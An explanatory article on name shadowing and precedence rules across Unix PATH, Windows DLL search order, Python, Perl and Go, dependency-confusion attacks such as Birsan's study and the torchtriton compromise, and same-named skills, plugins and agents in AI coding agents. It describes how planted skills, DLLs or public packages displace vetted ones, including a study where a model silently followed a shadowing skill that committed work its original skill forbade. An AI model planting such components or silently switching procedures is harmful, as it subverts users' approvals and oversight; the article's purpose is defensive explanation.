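# Name Shadowing and Precedence Rules in Operating Systems, Package Managers and AI Agents

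## How a program turns a name into a component

Name shadowing occurs when a program uses one software component in place of another with the same name, leaving the other in place, unchanged and unused. It can happen wherever programs request components by name without specifying the exact file. A command shell given the word `sort` searches several directories for a program with that name. An installer searches one or more online catalogues for a named package, and an AI agent asked to review code may search for instructions called "review". Resolution is the process of turning such a name into a particular file, package, skill or tool, and the search path is the ordered list of places where the program looks. If two or more components match the name, there is a name collision, and a precedence rule determines which one the program uses.

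Most name collisions are harmless. A collision matters when one of the components is vetted, meaning that someone with authority has reviewed or approved it, or that it shipped with the product. People then trust the name, so they also trust a different component that uses it.

A package registry, which Python programmers call an index, is a public or private catalogue from which an installer downloads packages by name. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits files and runs commands until the task is done. A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, with instructions for one kind of task, and sometimes scripts. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Skills and servers often come together in an installable bundle called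 a plugin. An agent works in a workspace, a directory it can usually write to, and its user may keep an allowlist of components or commands that can run without asking the user.

### The procedure

To resolve a name, a program searches each location on its search path and collects every component with that name. It drops those that do not fit, such as a package for the wrong operating system. If none remain, it reports an error. If one remains, it uses that one. If several remain, it applies its precedence rule to choose between them. Many programs instead stop at the first match, so they have no record of any other candidates.

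An agent can resolve a name collision between skills before its language model reads anything. *How to add skills support to your agent*, Agent Skills' guide to an open skill format that several coding agents share, describes how an agent scans its skill directories when a session starts and reads a name and description from each SKILL.md. The agent stores these, with the file's location, in a table keyed by name. The model then receives a catalogue of names and descriptions, and the full instructions load only once the model or the user activates a skill. Because the table holds one entry per name, if two skills are called "review", the catalogue lists only one and gives the model no sign of the other. For this reason the guide advises developers to log a warning whenever one skill shadows another.

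### Six rules for a collision

Suppose a coding agent ships with a vetted component called "review" in its install directory. The vetted component lists the problems in recent changes and edits nothing. The project folder holds another component called "review", which fixes any problems it finds and commits the result. The search path lists the project folder before the install directory, and a developer asks for "review".

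When a program uses the first match it finds, the local copy runs if the local directory is searched first, and the vetted copy runs if the install directory is searched first. The resolver in mcp-methods, a framework for building MCP servers, follows this rule. According to the project's *Three-Layer Skill Composition*, it searches the user project's own skills, then shared packs, then bundled defaults, and the first skill found with a given name replaces any later ones without merging their texts. *PEP 766* (Sarahan, 2024), a draft proposal on Python packaging, calls the same rule "index priority" when the places searched are package registries.

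If the last component loaded takes precedence, the same search path gives the opposite result. The program loads the local copy, then replaces it with the vetted copy, which runs. LangChain's Deep Agents software uses this rule for skills, giving precedence to sources listed later. A developer who moves between products can therefore get the order of precedence in a list of directories backwards.

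Where the highest version wins, the order of places doesn't matter. If the vetted copy is version 1.4 and the local copy is 2.0, the local copy runs. Python's standard installer, pip, checks all its locations without ranking them and takes the best match by version number. Sarahan calls this "version priority" and considers it most useful when the registries are equally trustworthy, as mirrors are. It offers no way to prefer a more trusted registry to a less trusted one. Astral, which makes the rival installer uv, restricts each package to the first registry that contains it and puts "unsafe" in the name of the setting that compares versions across all registries, because that setting permits dependency confusion, in which a public package displaces a private one.

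A program can also load neither "review" and report an error until someone renames or removes one copy. The Go programming language does this for imports when two or more modules already in the build provide the same package. When Go has to look up a new module for a package, it takes the one with the longest matching path, so even a strict tool may apply different rules at different stages.

A program can avoid the conflict by keeping both components under qualified names. The developer would then ask for `product:review` or `project:review`, where the prefix is a namespace tied to an owner or source. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, describes such prefixes for skills that come from plugins. But people still type the bare name "review", and the program then has to apply one of the other rules to interpret it.

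The remaining option is to list both components in the catalogue and let the language model pick the one whose description seems to suit the request. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can list two skills with the same name and choose between them this way, according to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*. The developer in the example could therefore get either component. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of similar skills installed side by side, notes that a model's choice can change from one run to the next.

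A product can offer more than one of these options. FastMCP, a toolkit for writing MCP servers, has a setting for duplicate tools that can keep the original, replace it with the new one (the default, with a warning in the log) or raise an error. If the tools have version numbers, it serves the highest version. The Agent Plugins specification of July 2026 fixes the layout of a plugin so that any agent can load it, but Sahu (2026), in *Packaged, But Not Portable*, found that it has neither a namespace for capabilities nor a precedence rule. Each agent's developer supplies its own precedence rule, so the same two plugins can behave differently on different agents. The specification's working group had considered portable identities for components but deliberately left them out because it thought rules for collisions would impose too much on developers.

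### The two conditions for replacement

Someone can make the name "review" lead to a different file without changing the vetted copy, the search path or the rule, by adding a candidate that beats the vetted copy. This requires write access (they can write to a place on the search path) and rank (that place, or the component in it, outranks the vetted copy). The next request for the name then leads to the new file. Rank isn't needed when the place with the vetted copy is unreachable, because a lower-ranked copy can then win by default. For this reason, Sarahan wants installers that rank their registries to stop on a network error instead of moving on to the next registry.

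Who controls rank depends on the rule:

| Rule | What lets the local "review" run | Who controls that |
|---|---|---|
| First found wins | The project folder comes before the install directory | Whoever sets the search path |
| Last loaded wins | The project folder loads after the install directory | Whoever sets the loading order |
| Highest version wins | A higher version number | Whoever writes the local copy |
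| Refuse to load | Nothing, though a duplicate stops both copies | Whoever writes the local copy can cause the stoppage |
| Keep both under qualified names | The bare name leads to the local copy | Whoever designed the handling of bare names |
| Let the model choose | A description that seems to fit the request better | In large part, whoever writes the local copy |

Under a "highest version wins" rule, adding a component can satisfy both conditions at once, because the person who adds it also sets its version number. Much the same is true when a model chooses components by their descriptions, since the person who adds a component also writes its description. A fixed search order is safer, but only if outsiders can't add components to the locations that take precedence.

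Security catalogues have long treated write access as the flaw. In its standard list of software weaknesses, MITRE uses the term "uncontrolled search path element" for a search path on which unintended actors control some location. The University of Bamberg's copy of the entry, *CWE-427*, gives the temporary directory `/tmp` and the current working directory as typical examples. The remedies in the copy of *CWE-427* from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-emergency team, include fixing the search path to known-safe directories, which removes write access, and using full path names, which makes the search unnecessary.

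*Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kumar, 2026) lists more conditions for an attack on systems in which one agent hands work to others by name. The attacker must control an agent that the system has already admitted, be able to set its name, and get it into the position that the lookup picks. These conditions amount to write access and rank. In addition, someone must later select an agent by the ambiguous name, and the trusted agent must be entitled to data or powers that the attacker's agent lacks. Without that difference in trust, a mix-up may affect only correctness or availability. In isolated tests of six open-source implementations, every request for the trusted agent went to the other agent with the same name. Three of the six take the first match and three keep the latest arrival, so neither order gives protection by itself.

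### Why a check of the vetted file finds nothing

A common way to check for tampering is to compare hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the contents changes the hash. An administrator who recorded the hash of the vetted "review" at approval can compute it again and compare the two.

When another file shadows the vetted copy, the vetted copy's hash still matches the approved value because nobody has altered that file. The match shows only that the vetted copy is intact. The search path, the precedence rule and the other candidates determine which copy runs, and the hash covers none of them. A hash helps only if the program computes it on the file that resolution has just selected and compares it with an approved value before anything runs.

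Signatures and credentials also don't show when a name has come to refer to a different component. In Kumar's example, an instruction to send a task to "payments" still appears to follow the operator's choice after the name has come to mean a different agent, and the attacker doesn't need to forge the trusted agent's keys. Installation records can miss the same kind of change. Sarahan argues that lockfiles, which list the packages an installer chose, should record the registry each package came from, since a name alone may later bring in a similar file from elsewhere.

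The developer in the example still types "review", the allowlist still contains that name, and the approval still stands, but the agent now edits and commits files instead of writing a list. *Skill Roulette* (2026), a study of how often coding agents invoke their skills, distinguishes a model's capabilities, which training develops, from tools, which provide the actions open to it, and skills, which supply procedures. Shadowing a skill therefore changes the procedure the agent follows, while shadowing a tool changes the action it takes. In both cases the agent gains or loses an ability without any change to its model or settings.

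Yan and colleagues recorded a case close to the invented one. A project skill called `checkpoint` saves a note for whoever takes over the work and forbids any change to the state of Git, the version-control system. With only that skill present, the model wrote the note and committed nothing. The researchers then added a similar skill with the same name in a second folder. The model used the new skill, committed the work, and did not name any skill in its reply. Both runs completed the task, so a test that checked only for completion would have passed both.

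### Four ways a second copy arrives

A second component named "review" may be an accident, an intended customisation, a planted attack, or something the agent wrote itself. These cases differ in who wrote the second copy and whether anyone with authority wanted it to run, but the resolver receives only a name and two candidates each time.

Names can clash by accident because different people choose the same ones. Sahu collected 68,072 plugin bundles from public repositories and found that 300 different owners had used the name `code-reviewer`. Of the bundles that offer a named capability, 81% shared at least one name with another bundle, and 74% did so with a bundle from a different owner. *Skill Roulette* cites a count of one skill marketplace in which 46.3% of listings shared a name with another, ignoring spelling differences. These figures describe whole collections, and a single user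 with a handful of plugins will meet far fewer clashes. Yan and colleagues describe a developer who asked for a project's self-improvement skill and got a personal fork of the same name, which ran on an unrelated repository. The developer noticed only on reading the output. A clash can also make both skills unavailable. In *Workspace Skill Resolution Issue with Identical Skill Names*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that when two repositories in a workspace define the same skill, it disappears from the list of commands.

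Many of these rules exist to allow customisation. An override is shadowing that a system's design permits, whether or not anyone approved the particular case. *Skilldex* (2026) presents a package manager for skills that lets a project's copy shadow the global one, so that a team can adapt a skill without changing the shared installation. In mcp-methods, the operator's own version takes precedence over the bundled one because otherwise every small change of method would mean rebuilding the program. The "review" example has a real counterpart in Claude Code, where a project skill called `code-review` replaces the bundled `/code-review`.

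A planted copy uses the same permission. Project skills come with the repository, which a developer may have just downloaded from a stranger. Agent Skills therefore suggests that agents load project skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. But that check covers the whole folder, so a user who trusts it in order to work on the code also lets in any skill that shares a name with a vetted one.

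An agent can replace a component with one it wrote itself, without any outsider being involved. Claude Code's bundled `/verify` skill builds and runs an application to confirm that a change works. If it has no recorded recipe for the project, it writes the steps that worked in a new skill file, also called `verify`, so that later runs and other agents can follow them. Under Anthropic's documented precedence rule, this file replaces the bundled skill if it is at the top level of the repository. Claude Code also watches its skill directories and picks up most changes within the running session. The agent has write access because its work requires it. Anthropic has approved this kind of replacement in general, but the agent wrote the new text, possibly minutes earlier, and a person may not have read it.

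## Search paths for commands, libraries and modules

Operating systems resolved names through search paths long before AI agents existed. Many originally included the current directory, the folder in which a user or program is working, in the search path. This was convenient for people running programs they had just written. But the current directory may also be a shared temporary folder, another user's home directory or a recently downloaded project, and a program that searches it will accept components from whoever put files there.

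### A shell command through PATH

When a user types `ls`, the Unix command that lists files, the shell searches the directories listed in PATH, a setting that each program normally passes on to the programs it starts. The shell checks the directories in order and runs the first executable file called `ls` that it finds, or prints "command not found" if there is none. If the user types a name with a slash in it, such as `/bin/ls`, the shell skips the search and runs that exact file. A single dot stands for the current directory, so `./ls` runs the `ls` in that directory.

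On a typical Linux machine, only an administrator can write to `/bin` and `/usr/bin`. Many users put a directory in their home folder at the front of PATH so they can install tools without an administrator's help. A file called `git` in that directory takes precedence over the system's `git` for that user. This is an ordinary override, but any program running under the user's account, including a coding agent, can usually create one.

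Listing the current directory in PATH is riskier, because it changes whenever the user moves to another folder, and strangers may have written the files there. PATH first appeared in 1979, in the Bourne shell of Seventh Edition Unix, and its default value put the current directory ahead of `/bin` and `/usr/bin`, as Russ Cox recounts in *Command PATH security in Go* (2021). In 1984, Grampp and Morris described how someone who enters a directory and types `ls` may run a planted program of that name instead. If that person is logged in as the administrator, the planted program has full control of the machine. Nearly all modern Unix distributions therefore leave the current directory out of a new user's PATH.

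MS-DOS and then Windows built the old behaviour into command lookup, so they searched the current directory first whatever PATH contained. The Windows command prompt, `cmd.exe`, still does this. Its successor, PowerShell, does not, which Cox takes as an apparent admission that the original design was a mistake. The same command typed in the same folder can therefore run different files in the two shells.

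Programs also start other programs by name, so the wrong program can run even if the user never types the ambiguous name. In January 2021 the Go project fixed such a flaw in `go get`, a command that downloads and builds packages but, under the project's rules, must not run code from them. Some packages contain C code, and for those Go starts a helper called cgo, which calls a C compiler by its bare name, `gcc`. The main `go` command looked for `gcc` from the directory where the user had started it, so its search didn't include the package's files. But cgo ran inside the downloaded package's folder, and on Windows its search began there. If the package contained a file called `gcc.exe`, cgo ran that file instead of the real compiler.

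Unix users were mostly unaffected because their PATH left out the current directory and Go does not mark the files it unpacks from modules as executable. Cox's team concluded that cgo should not have searched for the compiler from an untrusted folder, and that a program the user runs only indirectly, through several other programs, should never accept a file from the current directory when it looks up a command. The `go` command now gives cgo the compiler's full path, and Go's own tools report an error if a search leads to the current directory.

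### A Windows library through the DLL search order

Windows programs share much of their code through dynamic-link libraries, or DLLs, which they load while running. Windows loads the exact file if a program gives a DLL's full path, but searches a set of directories if the program gives only a file name. An attacker who controls one of those directories can make the program load a malicious copy. Microsoft's *Secure loading of libraries to prevent DLL preloading attacks* calls this a DLL preloading attack, and researchers also call it DLL planting or hijacking. Reports of it "resurface every now and then", according to Microsoft's *Triaging a DLL planting vulnerability* (2018).

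Microsoft's *Dynamic-link library search order* lists several checks that Windows makes for a conventional desktop application before it searches any ordinary folder. Windows first applies any redirections, including those in the application's manifest, a file that describes the components it needs. It then checks whether a DLL with the same name is already in memory, no matter which folder it came from. Next it checks KnownDLLs, a list of system libraries in the Windows registry, and uses the system's own copy of any DLL listed there. Windows would therefore normally ignore a file planted under one of those names in the application's folder. Recent versions of Windows 11 also check packages that the application has declared as dependencies.

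If none of these checks settles the matter, Windows goes through the folders in this order:

| Order | Folder | Who can usually write to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The folder from which the application loaded | Administrators for a protected install folder; the user for a program run from a downloads folder |
| 2 | The system folder | Administrators |
| 3 | The 16-bit system folder | Administrators |
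| 4 | The Windows folder | Administrators |
| 5 | The current folder | Depends on where the user or program is working |
| 6 | The directories in PATH | Varies from one directory to the next |

The loader searches the application's own folder before the system folder so that a program can ship with the exact library version it needs. This is safe when only an administrator can write to that folder. But when a user runs an installer from the downloads folder, the installer could load any file a browser has saved there under the name of a library it needs.

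The table shows the order with SafeDllSearchMode switched on. With it off, the current folder moves up to second place, ahead of the system folder. Microsoft's *Dynamic-Link Library Security* dates the safer default to Windows XP Service Pack 2 and says only that it increases the chances that Windows finds a legitimate copy before a malicious one. Even with the setting on, if a program asks for a library that is in none of the first four folders, perhaps because the library belongs to an optional feature, Windows still searches the current folder and loads any file there with the right name.

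Microsoft (2010) described a registry setting that removes the current folder from the search. The Windows default left it in, and Microsoft called that default "the least secure setting". The current folder is still in the standard search order.

An application can remove the current folder from its own DLL search order by calling SetDllDirectory with an empty string. If it passes a folder name instead, Windows searches that folder immediately after the application's own folder and before the system folder. The call also affects programs that the application starts afterwards, so a program's search order can depend on which program launched it.

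Loading a library by its full path, the usual remedy, protects only that library. If it depends on others, Windows searches for them as if the program had requested them by just their names, according to Microsoft. Developers can protect those too by restricting the whole search to folders they choose, such as the system folder alone. Packaged applications, which Windows installs in a self-contained form, have a shorter default search order that ends at the system folder and includes neither the current folder nor PATH.

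### A Python import through sys.path

When a Python program runs `import random`, Python looks for a module of that name in the locations listed in `sys.path`. Python's *The initialization of the sys.path module search path* gives their order. The directory that holds the running script comes first, followed by any directories in the user's PYTHONPATH setting, the standard library, and finally `site-packages`, where installers put third-party packages.

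By default, Python searches the script's own folder before the standard library on every operating system. A file called `random.py` in that folder therefore shadows the standard `random` module, but an installed package called `random` does not, because Python searches `site-packages` last. Directories in `PYTHONPATH` also come before the standard library. The variable applies to every version of Python on the machine, so adding a directory for one project can change what another project imports.

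The first entry in Python's module search path depends on how the user starts Python. If the user runs a script by its file name, the first entry is the script's directory, regardless of the current directory. If the user starts a module with `-m`, runs code with `-c` or opens the interactive prompt, the first entry is the current directory. A tool installed in a protected directory can therefore have that directory as its first entry when run as a script, but have an unprotected project directory when run with `-m` from inside a downloaded project.

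Many of these collisions are accidents. In *Test Python 3.11 beta1 with PYTHONSAFEPATH=1* (2022), Stinner, a Python core developer, gives an example of what he describes as a common problem for people learning Python. A short dice program imports the standard `random` module, but the same folder contains a broken file called `random.py`, so the program stops with a syntax error. If that file had worked and contained the expected functions, it would have replaced the standard module without an error message.

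### Preloading and the hijacking of execution flow

Linux also lets a library override single functions from other libraries. The dynamic linker, which loads a program's libraries when it starts, can first load extra ones listed in the LD_PRELOAD environment variable or the file `/etc/ld.so.preload`. If a preloaded library contains a function called `read`, programs generally call it instead of the standard library's `read`. Developers use this to test and debug software. Ordinarily only an administrator can write to `/etc/ld.so.preload`, but users can set LD_PRELOAD for programs they start.

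MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruder techniques, groups these methods under T1574. *Hijack Execution Flow* (2020, last revised September 2026) defines the family as running malicious code by hijacking the way an operating system runs programs. Intruders use it to gain higher privileges, to get past controls on which programs may run, and to keep a foothold, because the hijacked program may run repeatedly. MITRE's examples include the malware Nightdoor, which uses a legitimate program to load a malicious DLL for its installation.

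MITRE's entry also includes attacks that don't use shadowing. COATHANGER, malware that Dutch intelligence services reported on FortiGate network devices in 2024, replaces shared libraries associated with system functions such as `read` with malicious ones. This changes the trusted files themselves, so comparing hashes could in principle reveal it. Two other cases in the entry depend on how Windows finds a library.

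Denis is a backdoor that Dahan described in a 2017 report on an intrusion called Operation Cobalt Kitty. Two Windows search programs, `SearchIndexer.exe` and `SearchProtocolHost.exe`, try to load a library called `msfte.dll`, which does not exist on the system. Denis supplies a malicious file with that name, and the programs load it. This isn't strictly shadowing, because there is no vetted copy to displace. The attacker therefore only needs write access to a folder that the programs search, regardless of its position in the search order.

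In the second case, a genuine component exists. ShimRat, malware that Klijnsma described in a 2016 report on a group called Mofang, can hijack the library `cryptbase.dll` within `migwiz.exe`, a Windows program for moving a user's files and settings. According to MITRE, this lets the malware raise its privileges and bypass User Account Control, the feature that asks for consent before a program gets administrator rights. The attacker gains because `migwiz.exe` can obtain rights that the malware lacks. This difference between the malware and its host closely resembles Kumar's condition for attacks between agents, which is that the two same-named components have different permissions.

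To defend against hijacking, MITRE recommends write-protecting install folders, using full path names, enabling SafeDllSearchMode and running tools that look for hijacking opportunities. It also suggests that developers put hashes of their libraries in manifest files.

### Taking the current directory out of the search

Removing the current directory from a search path takes little code, but people's habits, scripts and installation systems rely on it being there. Four projects have handled this conflict differently.

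The command `sudo` runs a single command with administrator's rights for a permitted user. If it searched that user's own PATH, a file in any folder the user can write to might run with those rights. Its `secure_path` setting replaces the user's PATH with a fixed list that the administrator controls. This excludes the private tool folders in the user's home directory and, unless the administrator has listed it, the current directory, so commands that normally work can seem to be missing under `sudo`. The user can still give a command's full path if the `sudo` policy permits it, and an administrator can add directories to the list or turn the setting off.

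**Perl.** Perl looks for modules in a list of directories called `@INC`, which used to end with the current directory. A module there was loaded only if no standard location had one of the same name. But many Perl programs try to load optional modules and carry on if they are missing. If such a program ran in a shared folder such as `/tmp` and an optional module was not installed, Perl would run any module of that name that another user had put there. SafeDllSearchMode leaves the same weakness open on Windows.

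Perl's developers first tried a narrower fix. According to the release notes for version 5.24.1, individual modules stopped searching the current directory for optional components. The developers had trouble with a widely used module called `base`, which treats every name it receives as optional. In 2017, version 5.26 removed the current directory from the default search list. The developers acknowledged in the release announcement, quoted in a GNU bug report, that the change "might cause discomfort to some users".

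Removing the current directory from Perl's search path caused the most problems during installation. Many modules on CPAN, Perl's public archive, come with an installation script that loads a helper from the module's own folder. *How removing . from @INC is about to break CPAN* (2016) warned that these scripts would not run without the current directory in the path. The Linux distribution Gentoo opened a tracker, *Perl modules fail due to "." removal from @INC*, which links more than two dozen bug reports and is now marked "fixed". The GNU report concerned SWIG, a tool for connecting programming languages, which would not build with the new version.

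Users can restore the old behaviour by setting PERL_USE_UNSAFE_INC to 1, or by building Perl with the exclusion turned off. The `cpan` installer sets the variable while it builds and tests a module, so much of the code that people downloaded still used the old search path at that stage. As a result, according to Perl's release notes for 5.26, a module can pass its tests with the current directory in the search path and then fail in normal use without it. The notes call the variable a "temporary crutch" that a later version will probably remove.

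The January 2021 repair covered Go's own tools, but other people's Go programs still followed the Windows rule of searching the current directory when they started a command by name. In *os/exec*, Cox (writing as rsc, 2021) proposed changing the standard package that programs use to start commands, so that the search stops with an error saying that the name leads to an executable in the current directory. He rejected simply skipping that directory, because a program that had always run a file from there might silently run a different file elsewhere on PATH, or report that it found nothing even though the file was there.

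Go adopted this proposal in version 1.19, in 2022. It is a form of the rule of refusing to load when there is a problem, and it has the same drawback. A stray `git.bat` could no longer take over a program, but it could stop the program from working. Two developers objected that they wanted to run `git` or `go` from PATH and ignore any file of the same name in an untrusted folder. Cox replied that silently departing from the system's usual search would cause confusion, and that users should probably delete the stray file. *A Go module that provides a stabler alternative to exec.LookPath()* describes a module that takes the approach the two developers wanted, avoiding commands in the current directory while still accepting those that PATH lists.

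In an earlier Go discussion, one participant wrote that he saw no security threat in running a program from the current directory, since Windows' own function for starting programs does the same. That argument holds when the user or the program's author chose the folder's contents, but not for `go get`, which had to work inside folders that strangers had filled.

The restriction also affected people who had set up a local override on purpose. One developer's projects needed different versions of certain tools, so each project installed its own in a `bin` folder and put that folder first on PATH. After the 2021 security release, which already applied the rule to Go's own commands, he had about 800 instructions to check. Later, a user of Bazel, a build system that deliberately uses relative directories in PATH, reported that the change blocked a code generator. In both cases the developers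 wanted the local copy, but the lookup could not distinguish it from a planted one.

Programs can run a local file by specifying it as `./prog`, and Go's documentation shows how to ignore the error for a single call. Setting `GODEBUG=execerrdot=0` restores the old behaviour for a whole program. The developers added this switch shortly before the release because they expected the change to break users' programs, and it was still in Go's source code in 2026. According to Go's release notes, Windows users can also use the NoDefaultCurrentDirectoryInExePath setting to make the package leave the current directory out of its search. Small errors in the lookup persisted for years, and Go's commit log records two fixes in July and August 2025 to how the lookup expanded entries such as "." and "..".

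By default, Python still puts the script's directory or the current directory at the front of `sys.path`. Version 3.11, released in October 2022, added an option, `-P`, and a setting, `PYTHONSAFEPATH`, that turn this off. The purpose, according to Python's release notes (2022), is to prevent accidental and malicious shadowing by modules in a local directory, which users can typically write to. With `-P`, Stinner's dice program ignores the broken `random.py` and prints a number.

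Stinner asked people to test the option and suggested that it might become the default, as in Perl, if it broke only a minority of uses. Steve Dower, another core developer, doubted that the benefit would justify the disruption. He often saw people rely on the existing first entry for all their imports without realising it, and he suggested a warning instead. Python's own test suite supports his point on a small scale, since several tests needed changes to work with the new setting (*gh-57684*) and one is skipped because an import fails under it.

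A distributor can make the safer choice for the software it packages without changing the behavior for everyone. Fedora's *Python* (2022), a plan for Fedora Linux 37, added `-P` to the first line of packaged Python scripts and let packagers opt out. These scripts seldom need modules from their own directory, often `/usr/bin`, but a student's first project usually needs modules from its own folder.

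Python's `-P` option removes only the automatic first entry from the module search path and keeps the entries from PYTHONPATH. The stricter `-I` option, added in version 3.4, also ignores PYTHONPATH and the user's personal package directory, according to Python's *Command line and environment*. Neither option is on by default. Python 3.15 came out on 9 October 2026, according to Python's release notes (2026), and its documentation still lists the script's directory, or the current directory, as the first entry.

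## Package managers that prefer a public copy of a private name

Package managers extend the search path for a program's dependencies (the packages it needs) to registries on the internet. PyPI (the Python Package Index) and the npm registry for JavaScript let anyone publish a package under a name that isn't already taken there. Companies keep packages for their own use in private registries, and the names of those packages may still be free on the public one. If an outsider registers such a name there, an installer that searches both registries finds two candidates. In a dependency confusion attack, it installs the outsider's package.

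Every installer has a default registry, and users can change its address or add other registries. Nesbitt (2026), in *package management is naming all the way down*, attributes dependency confusion to this, because a public registry and a private one can then contain packages with the same name.

### A worked example with pip

Suppose a company called Acme keeps versions 1.4 and 1.5 of its `acme-billing` package on a private index. Its programs require `acme-billing` 1.0 or later. An outsider publishes `acme-billing` 9.0 on PyPI. A developer at Acme then runs pip with `--extra-index-url` set to the address of the private index.

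That option makes pip search the private index as well as PyPI. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a proposal to prevent these attacks, describes how pip then chooses a file. Pip lists every `acme-billing` file on both indexes, which gives it versions 1.4, 1.5 and 9.0. It drops files that don't suit the machine or don't match any hashes the user has recorded, then takes the best match from the rest, regardless of which index holds it. Version 9.0 meets the requirement and is higher than 1.5, so pip installs the outsider's package instead of Acme's.

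The outsider can therefore publish a package under Acme's private name, since PyPI accepts any unclaimed name, and pip will prefer it to Acme's own. If Acme asked for exactly version 1.5, pip would reject 9.0, but Acme still wouldn't have specified which registry to use.

Stufft traces the underlying fault to how pip merges separate sets of names. The two packages called `acme-billing` are unrelated, but pip treats their files as versions of one package. Merging is sometimes correct. The piwheels index, for example, supplies extra builds of PyPI packages for the Raspberry Pi, and its users want pip to treat both indexes as one. Pip can't distinguish the two situations from the names alone.

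This behaviour has an entry in CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities. The entry, reproduced in Safety's *CVE-2018-20225*, covers all versions of pip and includes a report that the behaviour is intended and that users are responsible for using `--extra-index-url` securely. Pip's developers have warned about the behaviour since version 21.1 but have not changed it.

In *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url*, Brabban tested several settings with a harmless package. He put version 0.0.1 on a GitLab registry to represent the private copy, and version 1.0.0 on PyPI.

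| Installer and setting | Copy installed |
|---|---|
| pip with no index option | Public, 1.0.0 |
| pip with the GitLab registry as `--extra-index-url` | Public, 1.0.0 |
| pip with the GitLab registry as `--index-url`, which replaces PyPI | Private, 0.0.1 |
| pip with `--index-url` at first, then an update with `--extra-index-url` | Private at first, then public |
| uv with the GitLab registry as `--extra-index-url` | Private, 0.0.1 |
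| uv with the `unsafe-best-match` setting | Public, 1.0.0 |

Changing the order of the two indexes made no difference to pip. The first row matters too, because a developer who forgets the option gets the public copy. Users may also have learned the risky command from a source they trust. ChatGPT recommended it to Brabban without mentioning the danger, and the GitLab issue *Dependecy Confusion via Lookup Request Forwarding to PyPi.org* asked the company to stop suggesting it on its own package pages.

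### Birsan's study of 2021

The security researcher Alex Birsan made the problem widely known in February 2021. Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021) recounts that he was reading a public PayPal project's `package.json`, the file that lists the packages a JavaScript project needs. Some of the names in it did not exist on the public npm registry, because PayPal had written those packages and kept them on an internal registry. Birsan wondered which copy would take priority if someone published packages with the same names on npm.

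Companies don't usually treat package names as secrets. The names can also leak through sources such as lock files, build logs, error messages and network lookups (McCann, 2026, *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*).

Birsan registered internal package names on npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the Ruby registry), and his packages reported back to him when a company's machine ran them. He reached more than 35 companies, including Microsoft, Uber, Tesla, Yelp and Shopify, according to Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies*. The companies' build systems fetched the public copies automatically, without anyone mistyping a name or choosing the wrong package. Willison (2021) noted in *10th February 2021* that Birsan earned over $130,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws.

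Duo's *keeping dependencies straight in the software supply chain* quotes Birsan calling the success rate "simply astonishing". The count of 35 companies doesn't give a rate, because it leaves out those he tried and failed to reach. The Ruby results come closer to giving one, since Birsan found internal Ruby names for only eight organisations and four of them were vulnerable. About three quarters of the reports he received came through npm, but he had also found JavaScript names more easily, so this doesn't show that npm was the weakest of the three.

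Organisations fixed their repositories or builds individually, according to *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of software supply-chain attacks. The foundation files the case closest to "Negligence" because it attributes the cause to how people had configured their package managers. The note in the CVE entry also puts the responsibility on pip's users. Brabban's results make that hard to accept in full, since pip chose the public copy both with the documented option for adding a private index and with no option at all.

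Others copied the method within about a week. On 16 February 2021 a developer at Qentinel, a software-testing company, reported that a build had failed while fetching internal libraries. The company traced the failure to suspicious packages on PyPI, according to PortSwigger's *Novel supply chain attack detected in the wild*. Qentinel might have taken longer to notice the packages if they had also done the internal libraries' job and the build had not broken.

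### The torchtriton package

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, offers stable releases and "nightly" builds of its latest code. In 2022 the nightly builds for Linux depended on a package called `torchtriton`, which the project kept on its own index. Users combined that index with PyPI, where nobody had registered the name.

Someone uploaded a malicious package named `torchtriton` to PyPI. PyTorch (2022) warned that anyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December had received it instead of the real `torchtriton`. The project learned of the problem on the afternoon of 30 December. Stable releases of PyTorch were unaffected.

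Since pip doesn't rank its indexes, it must have chosen the copy on PyPI as the better match, most likely because that copy had a higher version number. PyTorch's explanation for the substitution, that PyPI "takes precedence", is true only of the outcome.

The package contained a program that collected the machine's name, the user's name, environment variables and files from the user's home folder. It also took files from the folder that usually holds SSH keys, which give access to other computers. The program sent this data to an outside domain, hidden in encrypted DNS queries. It ran only when code imported the `triton` module, which PyTorch did not do by default, so fewer machines lost data than installed the package.

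Wiz's *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the uploader later denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Outsiders could not easily confirm the deletion, and demonstrating the flaw did not require the contents of people's files.

PyTorch renamed its dependency to `pytorch-triton` and registered a placeholder package on PyPI so nobody else could use the new name. It also withdrew the affected nightly builds and asked PyPI's security team for ownership of the old name.

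### Claiming the name in public

A placeholder works because the attack requires a name that is free on the public registry. But a company needs a placeholder for every internal package on every public registry its installers search, and has to keep each one for as long as any program uses the name. Stufft adds that a name may already belong to someone else, or that a registry's policy may forbid placeholders.

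An organisation can register a scope on npm, such as `@acme`, and then only its members can publish packages whose names begin with `@acme/`. (An npm scope is a namespace, unlike the installation scopes of AI agents.) Arcjet's *Security concepts* recommends reserving the scope on the public registry and adding a line to each project's settings that sends all requests for `@acme` packages to the private registry.

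Acme needs both steps. If it only adds the line, a machine without that line will query the public registry, where an outsider may have registered `@acme`. Reserving the scope stops outsiders from publishing under it, but npm still can't locate the private packages without the line. With both steps, a machine missing the line gets an error and installs nothing. Older internal packages without a scope remain exposed until Acme renames them and updates every program that uses them.

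Stufft doubted that scopes would help Python as much. They belong to one registry, as ordinary names do, so they mainly let users write one rule for a whole group of packages. He argued that JavaScript developers seldom run their own registries, while the Python community encourages people to do so.

The Go language goes further by including an internet address in each package name to show where the package comes from. Stufft considered globally unique names for Python but rejected them because they would have meant renaming every package outside PyPI and changing assumptions that Python's tools had relied on for decades.

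### Restricting where the installer looks

With `--index-url`, pip searches only the private index, so it does not consider a public `acme-billing` for installation. But Acme's programs also need public packages, so the private registry has to supply those too, either by storing copies or by forwarding requests to PyPI.

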